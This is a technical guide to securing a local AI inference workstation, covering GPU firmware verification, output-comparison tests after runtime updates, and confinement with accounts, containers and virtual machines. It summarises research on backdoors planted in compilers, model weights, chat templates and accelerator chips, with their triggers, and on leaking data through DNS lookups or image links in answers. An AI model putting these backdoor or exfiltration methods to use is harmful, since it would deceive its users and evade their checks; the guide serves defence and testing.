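Arm's Mali GPUs, common in phones and single-board computers, contain a small processor that schedules work. Lu, Deng and colleagues (2025) found in *MOLE* that this processor's firmware loads without verification. They altered the firmware to write a test value into ordinary memory and then into memory that was supposed to be off limits, and both writes succeeded. In their full attack, the malicious firmware waits until the GPU's data is decrypted, then reads it.

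An attacker needs control of the kernel to load the altered firmware. On an ordinary device, someone with that control can usually read the data anyway, so the attack mainly defeats systems that try to protect GPU data from the kernel. The missing verification also matters for updates. Arm supplies the closed firmware to device makers, and some of them post it on GitHub, where an attacker could offer a malicious version on a convincing fake page.

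Hasan (2025), in *FAARM*, proposes a fix. As with model files, an attacker could replace the firmware between the check and its use, so a check by the kernel before loading wouldn't be enough. FAARM moves both steps into the secure monitor, the most privileged software on an Arm processor:

1. Hash the firmware and verify the vendor's signature, which covers the hash and a manifest containing the version number.
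2. Reject the firmware unless its version is higher than the last accepted one.
3. Write it to the GPU processor's memory and lock that memory against changes.
4. Save the new version number.

The published procedure has two problems. Step 2 rejects a version equal to the last accepted one, so a device that reloads its firmware at each start would reject the same release the second time. The procedure also hashes the firmware before copying it, so another processor core might change the firmware in between, unless the monitor first makes a private copy and checks that copy.

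FAARM's verification took 1.34 milliseconds on average over 100 runs, or 1.56 with locking. Hasan measured this in a software emulation on Google Colab, an online programming service, rather than on a Mali GPU, so the timing shows little about a real device. The prototype also blocked every simulated attack, but Hasan wrote both the attacks and the defence. The idea is sound, since phones already use secure monitors for similar jobs. FAARM checks firmware only on the device itself, and Hasan leaves a signed report for a remote verifier to future work.

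### When a bad version matches

If a GPU's measurements all match Nvidia's list, that shows the card is running what Nvidia listed, but the listed version may still be unsafe or deceptive. *EnclaveX* (2026), a paper on confidential AI, describes such a GPU as one that "is assumed to be in an expected state". Nvidia advertises its attestation tools less carefully, with the words "Establish Absolute Trust in Your GPU Infrastructure".

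As with an SBOM, reference values from a compromised build server may describe the altered firmware, and every infected card will then pass. An old version with a known flaw can also pass, because the verifier fetches the reference values for whatever version the card reports. Nvidia can revoke the certificate behind an old reference file or put it on hold, which adds a warning to the result. An owner who doesn't want to depend on Nvidia to do this needs to set a minimum version.

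Measurements also describe software as it was when it loaded. The malformed model file that made Ollama leak its memory didn't change Ollama's program file, so even a perfect report would have been the same before and after the attack.

### Measuring one machine before and after an update

1. **Save the old state.** Request a signed report from the TPM and store it on the second computer with the measurement log.
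2. **Update one layer at a time.** Start with the system firmware, then update the kernel and finally the driver, with a restart and a new report after each. If all three change at once, the owner can't tell which update altered a register. Check for one-way steps first. On Nvidia's HGX Hopper servers, NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* rules out going back to firmware 1.7.1 or earlier from 1.8.0 or later when using these protections.
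3. **Explain every change.** Compare the registers with the table above. If one changes unexpectedly, run the command below on the old and new logs to find the entry responsible.

```
tpm2_eventlog /sys/kernel/security/tpm0/binary_bios_measurements
```

4. **Check what is in memory.** `cat /proc/driver/nvidia/version` shows the kernel driver that is running. It should match the installed package, as should the GSP version from `nvidia-smi -q`. A malicious driver could fake both, so this step mainly catches a forgotten restart.
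5. **Investigate from outside.** If something looks wrong, start the machine from a USB stick made on another computer. Hash the driver and firmware files from there and compare them with a freshly downloaded copy of the package.
6. **Run the GPU check if the card supports it.** Accept the result only if the overall result is true, the nonce matches, `secboot` is true, `dbgstat` is "disabled" and there is no warning. The driver and VBIOS versions must be the ones the owner approved, and the `ueid` must be that of the owner's own card. Only then load the model and send it a contract.

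## Testing whether the updated runtime still gives the right outputs

A machine can run only the firmware and software its owner approved and still give wrong answers, usually because of a mistake. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes two cases from online AI services. At Anthropic, a fault stopped the service from choosing the most likely tokens (the pieces of words that a model produces one at a time). Nobody noticed for weeks, although some answers to English questions contained Thai or Chinese characters. In the other case, some companies offered copies of the open model Kimi K2 whose calls to other programs scored only 61–72% for similarity to those of a reference copy.

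An update to a local runtime can introduce the same kind of fault without changing the model file. An attacker can also introduce such a fault deliberately, as researchers have shown with compilers and chips.

### Backdoors outside the model file

Some runtimes use a deep-learning compiler to turn a model's weights into calculations for a particular chip. vLLM, for example, can use PyTorch's compiler, while llama.cpp comes with ready-made routines.

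In *ImpNet*, Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) altered TVM, a widely used model compiler, much as Thompson had altered a compiler for ordinary programs. Their version adds a small trigger detector to the models it compiles. For text, the trigger can be the spacing of the word "and". When a filter for harmful content received a threatening text with the right spacing, the added code overrode the model's output and the text passed. The backdoor doesn't use the weights, so examining the model file wouldn't reveal it. It added about 600 lines to a 12,000-line function in the compiled program, and a reviewer would need to know what to look for.

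Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, planted a backdoor by altering the model, without changing the compilers. Compilers speed up a model by merging and reordering its calculations, which changes the results very slightly. Suppose an input with the trigger produces 0.9999998 at some point in the original model and 1.0000003 in the compiled one. An attacker can set a threshold of 1 there and train the rest of the model to give a chosen answer when the value exceeds it. The original model behaves normally even with the trigger, and four backdoor detectors did not flag it.

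The team could also limit the backdoor to one setup. It worked 99.79% of the time with PyTorch's compiler on a GPU, but the trigger did no better than chance with other compilers or on the CPU. A benign update that reorders a runtime's calculations could therefore activate a backdoor that was already in the model.

Chen and colleagues also examined 100 popular image models from Hugging Face and, for 31 of them, found input patterns that made compilation change the answer. They searched for inputs on which a model's top two answers were almost tied, so the result is less serious than it sounds.

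*Trusted Weights, Treacherous Optimizations* (2026) applies the same idea to large language models, which is closer to a local user's situation. The attacker publishes a model or adapter that behaves well when PyTorch runs each operation as written. It misbehaves when the user has turned on an ordinary speed-up, such as PyTorch's compiler or 8-bit quantisation, and the input contains the trigger.

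Warnecke, Speith and colleagues (2023), in *Evil from Within*, put the backdoor in the hardware. They modified the design of a commercial AI accelerator so that it swaps 30 of a model's weights while loading them. The model file and everything else outside the accelerator stay the same. The change enlarged the circuit by 0.24% and didn't slow it down. The attacker has to tamper with the chip's design or manufacture, obtain the victim's model, and later load the replacement weights, for example through an over-the-air update. Warnecke and colleagues consider this realistic for states and multinational corporations.

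| Work | What the attacker controls | Tested on | Success with the trigger | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clifford and colleagues | The compiler | Image and text models | 100% | No change |
| Chen and colleagues | The model | Six image models, three compilers, processor and GPU | 96.6–100% | 0.3 to 3 percentage points below a clean model |
| Chen and colleagues | The model | BERT and RoBERTa, two text models | About 99% | Up to 2 points below a clean model |
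| Warnecke and colleagues | The chip, and later the device | One traffic-sign model | 78.15% | About 94%, as without the backdoor |

The three papers in the table describe laboratory demonstrations and mention no real victims. This is only mildly reassuring, because a victim would be unlikely to notice an attack. Attackers have reached the tools involved, since Clifford and colleagues cite a malicious dependency that got into PyTorch. For a small office, though, ordinary faults are much more likely than these attacks and easier to find with output tests.

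### Why honest runtimes disagree

The old and new runtimes often give different answers to the same prompts even when both work properly, so comparing their answers can't by itself show whether the update is faulty.

One reason outputs can differ after an update is that computers round after each step of a calculation. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. Working from left to right, it gets 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which it rounds to 101. Real chips keep more digits, but a model adds up billions of numbers, and a new runtime, driver or GPU may add them in a different order.

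The order can change between two runs on the same machine. A server often processes several requests together as a batch, and LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that GPU routines split up their sums differently for different batch sizes. One person's answer can therefore depend on how many colleagues are using the server. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, considers this the main reason that online services give varying answers (quoted in Willison, 2025). In a test by the company, cited by Karvonen and colleagues, 1,000 identical requests to a large Qwen model produced 80 different answers, although the model had to pick the most likely token every time.

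Settings can make a bigger difference than rounding. Two runtimes that quantise the weights differently are effectively running different models. Some runtimes can also compress the KV cache, which stores intermediate results for the text so far. Sampling adds deliberate randomness because the runtime draws each token at random, using the probabilities the model assigns. If the temperature is set to 0, the runtime always takes the most likely token, and if the seed is fixed, it should repeat the same random draws.

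Thinking Machines has published GPU routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and has shown that Qwen3-8B gives repeatable answers under vLLM when it uses them. The runtime SGLang has a similar mode, built on this work, but it is slower than normal operation. Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026) puts the overhead at about 34%, though this is only a rough guide because the slowdown varies with the model and hardware. At that rate, a one-hour test would take about 80 minutes, which is acceptable if the owner uses the mode only for testing.

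These routines guarantee identical results only on the same hardware with the same software, so answers may still change after an update. But two identical machines using these routines with the same release, model and settings should produce exactly the same probabilities, so any difference means something is wrong with one of them. Comparing them can't reveal a fault or backdoor that both machines received from the vendor.

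### Comparing the old, the new and an independent runtime

A comparison test uses the same weights, prompts and settings on the old runtime, the new one and a third from different developers. It should compare the probabilities of the tokens as well as the text. Suppose the model is summarising a contract and has written "Payment is due within". The runtimes might give these probabilities for the next token:

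| Next token | Old runtime | Sound update | Faulty update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 62% | 61% | 47% |
| 14 | 31% | 32% | 46% |
| All others | 7% | 7% | 7% |

At temperature 0, all three write "30", so comparing the text shows no difference. A convenient measure is the gap between the natural logarithms of the probabilities. The gap is ln 0.62 − ln 0.61 = 0.016 for the sound update and ln 0.62 − ln 0.47 = 0.277 for the faulty one, about 17 times as large. With a slightly different contract, the faulty update might well write "14".

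Comparing probabilities alone isn't enough either, because in a fault like Anthropic's, the model can calculate the right probabilities and the runtime still choose the wrong token.

The third runtime should share as little as possible with the other two. LM Studio and Jan run llama.cpp, and Ollama uses much of its code, so none of them is an independent check on it. Hugging Face's Transformers library is a better choice, especially on the CPU, where it also avoids the GPU, its driver and Nvidia's libraries. Warnecke and colleagues likewise suggest comparing many outputs from the accelerator with those of the same quantised model running in software. For a fair comparison with llama.cpp, the owner can use unquantised 16-bit weights in both runtimes and make the GGUF file from the same safetensors files that Transformers loads.

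If only the new runtime's output differs, the update is the likely cause. If the new and independent runtimes agree and the old one differs, the update may have fixed a fault. If all three agree, they could still share a problem, such as poisoned weights or an altered chat template. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) shows that a chat template can carry a backdoor.

### Telling a fault from noise

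Karvonen and colleagues developed a method called Token-DiFR that checks a finished answer against a trusted copy of the model. It relies on the way vLLM and most modern runtimes draw a random token. The runtime gives each possible token a score, adds a random number generated from the seed, and picks the highest total. A checker with the same seed can repeat the draw:

| Token | Model's score | Random number | Total |
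|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 5.0 | 0.2 | 5.2 |
| 14 | 4.6 | 0.9 | 5.5 |
| 60 | 2.0 | −0.1 | 1.9 |

The correct choice is "14". If the answer contains "14", the difference is 0. If it contains "30", the difference is 5.5 − 5.2 = 0.3, which might come from rounding. If it contains "60", the difference is 3.6, which is much harder to explain. The checker averages these differences over many tokens, with a cap on extreme values, and compares the result with a threshold measured on trusted runs.

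The team tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, with about a million tokens for each setup. Over 98% of tokens matched exactly when the setup was honest, so the method needs a fair amount of text. The table shows roughly how much text it needed to reliably tell faulty runs from honest ones, with false alarms limited to 1%.

| Fault | Tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Weights in 4 bits, not 16 | 300 |
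| Wrong random seed | 100–500 |
| KV cache in 8 bits | 1,000–5,000 |
| Temperature 1.1, not 1.0 | A few thousand if the checker has the same hardware and software |

For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the average difference didn't reliably reveal the temperature fault when the trusted runs came from several kinds of GPU. Running that model in Hugging Face's software instead of vLLM caused differences about as large as those from the 8-bit cache. An owner therefore needs one threshold for updates to the same runtime and a looser one for comparisons with the independent runtime.

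Token-DiFR adds no work for the machine that generates the answer. The checker has to run the model once over the finished text, which is typically three to five times as fast as generating it. A second method, Activation-DiFR, compares compressed copies of the model's internal values and can detect 4-bit weights from two tokens. But it requires modifying the runtime to save those values, and it doesn't check how the runtime chose its tokens.

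Without a shared seed, a checker can measure how improbable the tokens were on average. Detecting faults such as quantisation this way takes roughly five to ten times as much text as it does with a shared seed, and an attacker can hide such a fault by adjusting the temperature. Mathematical proofs of correct computation would give much stronger assurance, but Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate that proving a single 2,000-token answer would take about 41 days of computing.

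### How many prompts a test needs

Suppose an update gives wrong answers to 1% of prompts. A randomly chosen prompt has a 99% chance of missing the fault, and *n* independent prompts all miss it with a probability of 0.99ⁿ. To bring this down to 5%, the test needs

*n* = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 = 298.1

or 299 prompts after rounding up. A fault that affects 10% of prompts needs only 29, and one that affects 0.1% needs 2,995.

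The calculation assumes that the tester recognises every wrong answer. If half of them look acceptable, the number of prompts needed rises from 299 to 598. It also assumes that the prompts resemble the office's real work. Testing 299 versions of the same question is hardly better than testing one, and 299 short questions will miss a fault that affects only long documents.

Random prompts are almost useless for finding a secret trigger. Clifford and colleagues estimate that their spacing trigger has 9⁷, or about 4.8 million, possible patterns. Suppose a tester knew what kind of trigger to look for and put one of these patterns, chosen at random, in every prompt. The chance of including the right one in 299 prompts would be 0.006%, and a 95% chance would take about 14 million prompts. Clifford and colleagues also searched a copy of Wikipedia and found no occurrence of the exact pattern. *Trusting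 What You Cannot See* (2026), which concerns online AI providers, concludes that a client can't detect a backdoor added during training while its trigger remains unknown.

A passed acceptance test is therefore good evidence against common faults in the office's kind of work, but very little evidence against backdoors, even if the office adds a few thousand prompts.

Checking real work is more promising, because the attacker has to use the trigger eventually. If the office also runs an important contract through an independent runtime, a backdoor in the usual runtime, compiler or chip should make the two outputs differ greatly when the trigger appears. This roughly doubles the computation, so it makes sense mainly for answers where a mistake would be serious.

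### An acceptance test for a small office

The following test uses 300 prompts with answers of up to 200 tokens each, or at most 60,000 tokens in total. At 40 tokens per second, one run takes up to 25 minutes.

1. **Collect the prompts.** Draw 300 at random from real work and remove the clients' details. Add about 20 special cases, such as the longest document the office handles and contracts whose penalty clause must appear in the summary. Keep the collection private, so that nobody can prepare a release to pass it.

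2. **Fix the settings.** Use the same model file, chat template, context length and number formats each time. Set the temperature to 0 and send one request at a time. Save the text and the probability of each token from the current runtime as the reference run.

3. **Measure the normal differences.** Make 19 more runs with releases that have worked well, some with one request at a time and some with four. This takes about eight hours, so it can run overnight. For each prompt, average the differences in log-probability from the reference run, stopping where the texts first differ, because later tokens are no longer comparable. For each run, record the average over the 300 prompts and the result for the worst prompt. Also record how close the reference run's top two tokens were wherever the texts split.

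4. **Set the limits.** Use the highest average and the highest worst-prompt result from the 19 runs. If a new release is no different from the trusted ones, it has about a 1 in 20 chance of exceeding each limit by luck. This is approximate, because runs of the same release resemble one another.

5. **Run the new release on the test machine.** Compare it with the reference run in the same way. Then repeat some prompts at the office's normal temperature and read the answers, because temperature 0 bypasses much of the sampling code.

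6. **Look at where the texts split.** A split is probably harmless if the reference run gave the two tokens 48% and 47%. It needs an explanation if the gap was wider than at any split in the trusted runs.

7. **Decide.** Accept the release if it stays within the limits, has no unexplained splits and handles the special cases correctly. Otherwise, repeat the run once. If it fails again, keep the old release, look in the release notes for changed defaults, and run the affected prompts on the independent runtime. If the change turns out to be deliberate and harmless, approve it and measure new limits.

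The worst-prompt limit is there because an average can hide a rare fault. Suppose the trusted runs have averages of up to 0.020 and no prompt above 0.15. A new release would average 0.006, but three of its prompts are badly wrong, with differences of 1.0. They add only

3 × 1.0 ÷ 300 = 0.01

to the average, which comes to about 0.016 and passes. The worst-prompt limit catches all three.

llama.cpp has a built-in tool that runs both releases on the same saved text, so it can compare their probabilities past the point where their own outputs would differ. The first command below stores the old release's probabilities for a file of prompts and answers, and the stored data can take several gigabytes. The second prints the average and largest differences between those probabilities and the new release's.

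```
old/llama-perplexity -m model.gguf -f saved.txt \
  --kl-divergence-base old.kld

new/llama-perplexity -m model.gguf \
  --kl-divergence-base old.kld --kl-divergence
```

The tool doesn't use the runtime's sampling code or chat template, so the office still needs to compare the ordinary answers. The office should also repeat the test after a driver or GPU firmware update, even if the runtime stays the same.

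## Limiting the damage an unverified component can do

A runtime that secretly copies every prompt to another computer can still give good answers and pass the acceptance test. Confinement limits what such a runtime can reach. The measures below start with the cheapest, and an owner can add each one to those before it.

### The account, the network and the model folder

Giving the runtime its own user account doesn't slow it down. The account limits what the runtime and the vendor libraries it loads can do, but it doesn't limit the driver. Ollama's Linux installer creates such an account, but on Windows and macOS Ollama runs under the user's own login. The account should hold no cloud access keys or passwords. It also shouldn't belong to the `docker` group, because members of that group can give themselves administrator rights.

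Ollama's Linux install script unpacks the release with administrator rights, so a malicious archive could put files outside Ollama's own folders, even if the service later runs under a separate account. It is safer to unpack the archive under an ordinary account, in its own folder, and set the service to run from there.

The next measures block outbound connections and make the model folder read-only. On Ubuntu, `sudo systemctl edit ollama` opens a settings file for the service, where the owner can add these lines:

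```
[Service]
NoNewPrivileges=yes
ProtectHome=yes
ReadOnlyPaths=/usr/share/ollama/.ollama/models
IPAddressDeny=any
IPAddressAllow=127.0.0.1
```

After a restart, `ollama pull` should fail with a connection error. If Open WebUI runs in a container, the last line also needs to include its address.

Blocking Ollama's internet access is inconvenient because the runtime can no longer download models itself. Lifting the block for each download would let a malicious runtime send out everything it had saved. The owner should therefore download models and releases from a different account and keep the runtime blocked at all times.

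A program can still leak data through DNS by hiding about 100 bytes in each name it looks up, so sending a 20,000-byte contract would take about 200 lookups. The settings above stop the runtime from contacting Ubuntu's DNS program over the network, but that program may also accept requests through local channels that the settings don't cover. A rule on the office router that blocks all of the machine's outbound traffic, including DNS, closes this gap. The router must then allow outbound traffic when the machine needs updates.

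### Why a graphics card is hard to confine

Every program that uses the GPU must communicate with its highly privileged kernel driver, even from inside a container. Some data-centre cards can be split into hardware slices, one for each user, but *PAGE404* (2026), a paper on attacks between such slices, notes that the users' containers still share one Nvidia driver. Nvidia's vGPU instead gives each user a separate driver inside a virtual machine.

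The card's direct access to main memory is another problem. An input-output memory management unit (IOMMU), a part of the processor or chipset, can restrict it. Suppose the driver gives the card pages 40 to 43 of main memory for exchanging data. If the card then asks for page 90, the IOMMU refuses. To see whether it is active, run:

```
cat /sys/kernel/iommu_groups/*/type
```

A line reading `DMA` or `DMA-FQ` means the IOMMU restricts that group of devices, and `identity` means the devices can reach all of memory. An error usually means the IOMMU is off.

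*GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-stage attack in which a program without administrator rights took over a computer that had its IOMMU on. The computer had an Nvidia RTX A6000, a common workstation card.

1. The program accessed certain rows of the card's memory so rapidly that neighbouring rows lost charge and single bits in them changed. This effect is called Rowhammer.
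2. One of those bits was in a page table, the map that determines which memory a program can use. The program could then rewrite its own map and reach all of the card's memory.
3. The program made the card write false values into the part of main memory where the driver collects messages from the GSP. The IOMMU allowed this because the driver has to share that memory with the card. The driver used a false count without checking it and wrote past the end of a buffer, which eventually gave the attacker full control of the operating system.

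The last stage worked with driver versions from 545.23.08 to 580.95.05, a range that includes the workstation's driver, 580.95. Lin and colleagues also confirmed the last stage on two other GPUs, but had to simulate the changed bits there. Malicious GSP firmware could probably skip the first two stages, since the GSP writes those messages anyway. The team recommends that the driver check everything it receives from the card. When they reported the attack in November 2025, Nvidia replied that it might update its Rowhammer notice.

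The attack fails if the card's error-correcting memory (ECC) is on. ECC takes 6.25% of the memory on cards of this kind and slows them by up to 10%. On a 48 GB card, that leaves 45 GB, so a model that needs 46 GB no longer fits. Attacks on ordinary computer memory have bypassed ECC by changing three or more bits at once, so ECC may not stop a more advanced version of this attack. On a machine that runs unverified software, ECC is still worth the lost memory and speed.

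*Beyond the Bermuda Triangle of Contention* (2025) describes an earlier attack that got around an IOMMU, called Thunderclap, in which malicious plug-in devices exploited memory that the operating system shared with them. The paper also treats the IOMMU's effect on speed as a matter for further research.

### Containers that gave access to the whole machine

A container gives a program its own view of files, processes and the network, but the program still uses the host's kernel. It takes an hour or two to set up and hardly affects speed. It can restrict a runtime, its libraries or a gateway.

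A container normally can't access the GPU. The Nvidia Container Toolkit, which runs on the host with administrator rights, adds the GPU and its libraries when the container starts. The toolkit has had at least four serious flaws since 2024.

| Flaw | Cause | Severity | Last affected version | First fixed version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-0132 | Gap between checking a file and using it | 9.0 or 8.3 | 1.16.1 | 1.16.2 |
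| CVE-2025-23359 | The fix for CVE-2024-0132 was incomplete | 8.3 | 1.17.3 | 1.17.4 |
| CVE-2025-23266 | A privileged program accepted settings from the container image | 9.0 | 1.17.7 | 1.17.8 |
| CVE-2026-24260 | Another gap between check and use | 8.5 | 1.19.0 | 1.19.1 |

CVE-2024-0132, a flaw in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, let a specially made container image reach the host's files. The Hacker News' *NVIDIA Container Toolkit Vulnerability* (2024) gives it a score of 9.0, and OSV's *CVE-2024-0132* (2024) gives 8.3.

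Openwall (2025) explains the weakness in a report on the incomplete fix. The toolkit took some CUDA files from a folder in the container and mounted them (made them available) in the container's library folders. An attacker could replace one of these files with a symbolic link (a pointer to another location), and the toolkit could then follow the link and mount a folder from the host. The attacker could only read that folder, but this may be enough, because a program can still contact Docker's control channel through a read-only folder and request a container with full access.

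The first fix restricted symbolic links, but an attacker could get around it with a shared folder and the right timing. Version 1.17.4 stopped mounting these files by default. Users can turn mounting back on, but GCVE (2025) warns that doing so removes the protection.

CVE-2025-23266 was simpler to exploit. Wiz found the flaw, and its *NVIDIAScape* explains that the toolkit starts a small helper program on the host whenever a GPU container starts. The helper received environment variables from the container image. One standard Linux variable makes a program load an extra library, so a malicious image could supply both the variable and the library. The helper would then run the attacker's code with full rights on the host. Owners who could not yet install version 1.17.8 could turn off the helper in the toolkit's settings.

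Wiz points out that a machine can be at risk even if it isn't reachable from the internet, because the attack arrives inside the image. A compromised pipeline, like LiteLLM's in October, could have put the attack in a runtime's official image. Owners who built their own image and copied only the runtime's files into it would probably have been safe from this flaw, because the release wouldn't have supplied any environment variables.

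Changing the toolkit's mode didn't reliably help either. CDI, a newer method that uses a list of the devices and files a container should receive, was not affected by CVE-2024-0132 or CVE-2025-23359. But the UAE Cyber Security Council notes that in versions before 1.17.5, CVE-2025-23266 affected only CDI, so an owner who had switched to it for safety could have been more exposed. CDI has been the default since 1.18.0.

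According to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260*, there is no practical workaround for the newest flaw, so the owner has to update. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* describe 1.17.8 and 1.19.1 only as bugfix releases and list no security fixes for them, so the owner also needs to read NVIDIA's security bulletins.

Wiz concludes that nobody should rely on a container as the only barrier and recommends adding a stronger one, such as a virtual machine. Wiz sells cloud security, but these four flaws in about two years support its advice. A container is still much better than running the runtime under a normal login. The commands below start the invented runtime Heron from an image that the owner built:

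```
docker network create --internal ai
docker run --gpus all --network ai --read-only --tmpfs /tmp \
  --cap-drop ALL --security-opt no-new-privileges \
  --user 1500:1500 -v /srv/models:/models:ro heron-own:4.2
```

The first command creates a network with no route to the outside, and the gateway's container can also join it. Old versions of Docker let DNS lookups leave such networks (CVE-2024-29018), so Docker needs updating too. The gateway doesn't need a GPU, so its container should start without one.

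### A virtual machine or a machine without a network

A virtual machine has its own kernel and, if the host passes the whole card through to it, its own Nvidia driver. The IOMMU then limits the card to the virtual machine's memory. This setup restricts the runtime, libraries and driver, along with most of what the GPU firmware can do to the host. A driver flaw such as the one in *GPUBreach* should let an attacker take over only the virtual machine, though *GPUBreach* didn't test this setup.

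The loss of speed is small. Walters and colleagues compared several systems in 2014 and found that GPU programs in a KVM virtual machine ran at 98–100% of their normal speed. Their hardware is old now, so an office should time its own model. The other costs are usually larger:

- The host can't use the card, so it needs a second graphics device for its screen.
- The virtual machine normally reserves all its memory at the start. If it has 32 GB, the host has 32 GB less.
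- Setting it up can take a day, and some motherboards group the card with other devices that then have to move with it.

WSL2, which runs Linux in a virtual machine inside Windows, doesn't give the same protection, because it uses the Windows graphics driver and the host keeps control of the card.

Disconnecting the machine from every network is the least convenient measure, because staff have to go to the machine and someone has to carry updates and documents across. Disconnection stops every layer, including the system firmware, from sending data out directly, provided the owner also removes the wireless card and unplugs the management controller's network port. It doesn't protect the data on the machine from damage, and a USB stick can carry stolen files out with the legitimate ones.

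### One malicious release under three arrangements

Suppose an intruder has altered a release of Ollama and the workstation runs it for five days. Staff paste in 40 documents a day, or 200 in total. The default arrangement is the one Ollama's Linux script sets up. The locked container combines all the measures up to and including the container. The virtual machine has its own GPU and no outbound network.

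| What the attacker wants | Default | Locked container | Virtual machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 200 documents | Can read them and send them out | Can read them but not send them out directly | Can read them but not send them out directly |
| Access keys | Any that the runtime's account can read | None | None |
| Other files on the workstation | Those that every account can read | None | None |
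| A lasting change to the model file | Possible | Blocked | Blocked if the host shares the folder as read-only |
| Control of the workstation | Possible during installation, or later through a driver or kernel flaw | Needs a flaw in the driver, the kernel or the container toolkit | Needs a flaw in the virtual-machine software or the host's hardware |
| Altered answers | Possible | Possible | Possible |

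An attacker who takes control of the workstation can remove the other restrictions and send out all 200 documents. The locked container therefore depends on an up-to-date driver and toolkit. The virtual machine's network block has to be on the host or the router, because an attacker who controls the virtual machine can switch off a firewall inside it.

For a small office with one workstation, the locked container is probably the best choice because it takes only an afternoon to set up and removes the easiest ways to steal documents. The virtual machine is worth the extra work if the office can't install driver fixes promptly, tries runtimes from little-known developers, or keeps very sensitive data on the same computer.

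### Harm that leaves with the answers

The runtime has to return answers to be useful, and a malicious one can put anything in them. Even inside the strictest virtual machine, it can leave a penalty clause out of a contract summary, so important answers still need the tests and independent runs described earlier.

Answers can also harm other machines. If a programmer asks for code, the runtime can add a line that installs a malicious package. The line does nothing in the container, but it takes effect when the programmer runs the code on a laptop that holds real access keys. A coding agent makes this worse because it may run the commands in an answer without anyone reading them. The runtime then effectively has the agent's permissions, so the agent needs a confined account too.

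A runtime that is blocked from the network can still leak data through its answers. Many chat windows display images from web links, so a malicious runtime can add a link to a tiny image on the attacker's server and put private text, such as part of a contract, in the address. The user's browser, which has normal internet access, then sends that text to the attacker when it fetches the image. Owners should turn off remote images in the chat window where they can, or block the browser from loading them.

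Malicious firmware can undermine confinement. System firmware helps set up the IOMMU and starts before the software that runs virtual machines, so a malicious version can weaken both. A server's management controller can also bypass confinement, so its network port belongs on a separate network that only administrators can reach. A graphics card keeps its stored firmware when the owner deletes a virtual machine, so if an attacker managed to replace that firmware, the next virtual machine to use the card would start with the malicious version.
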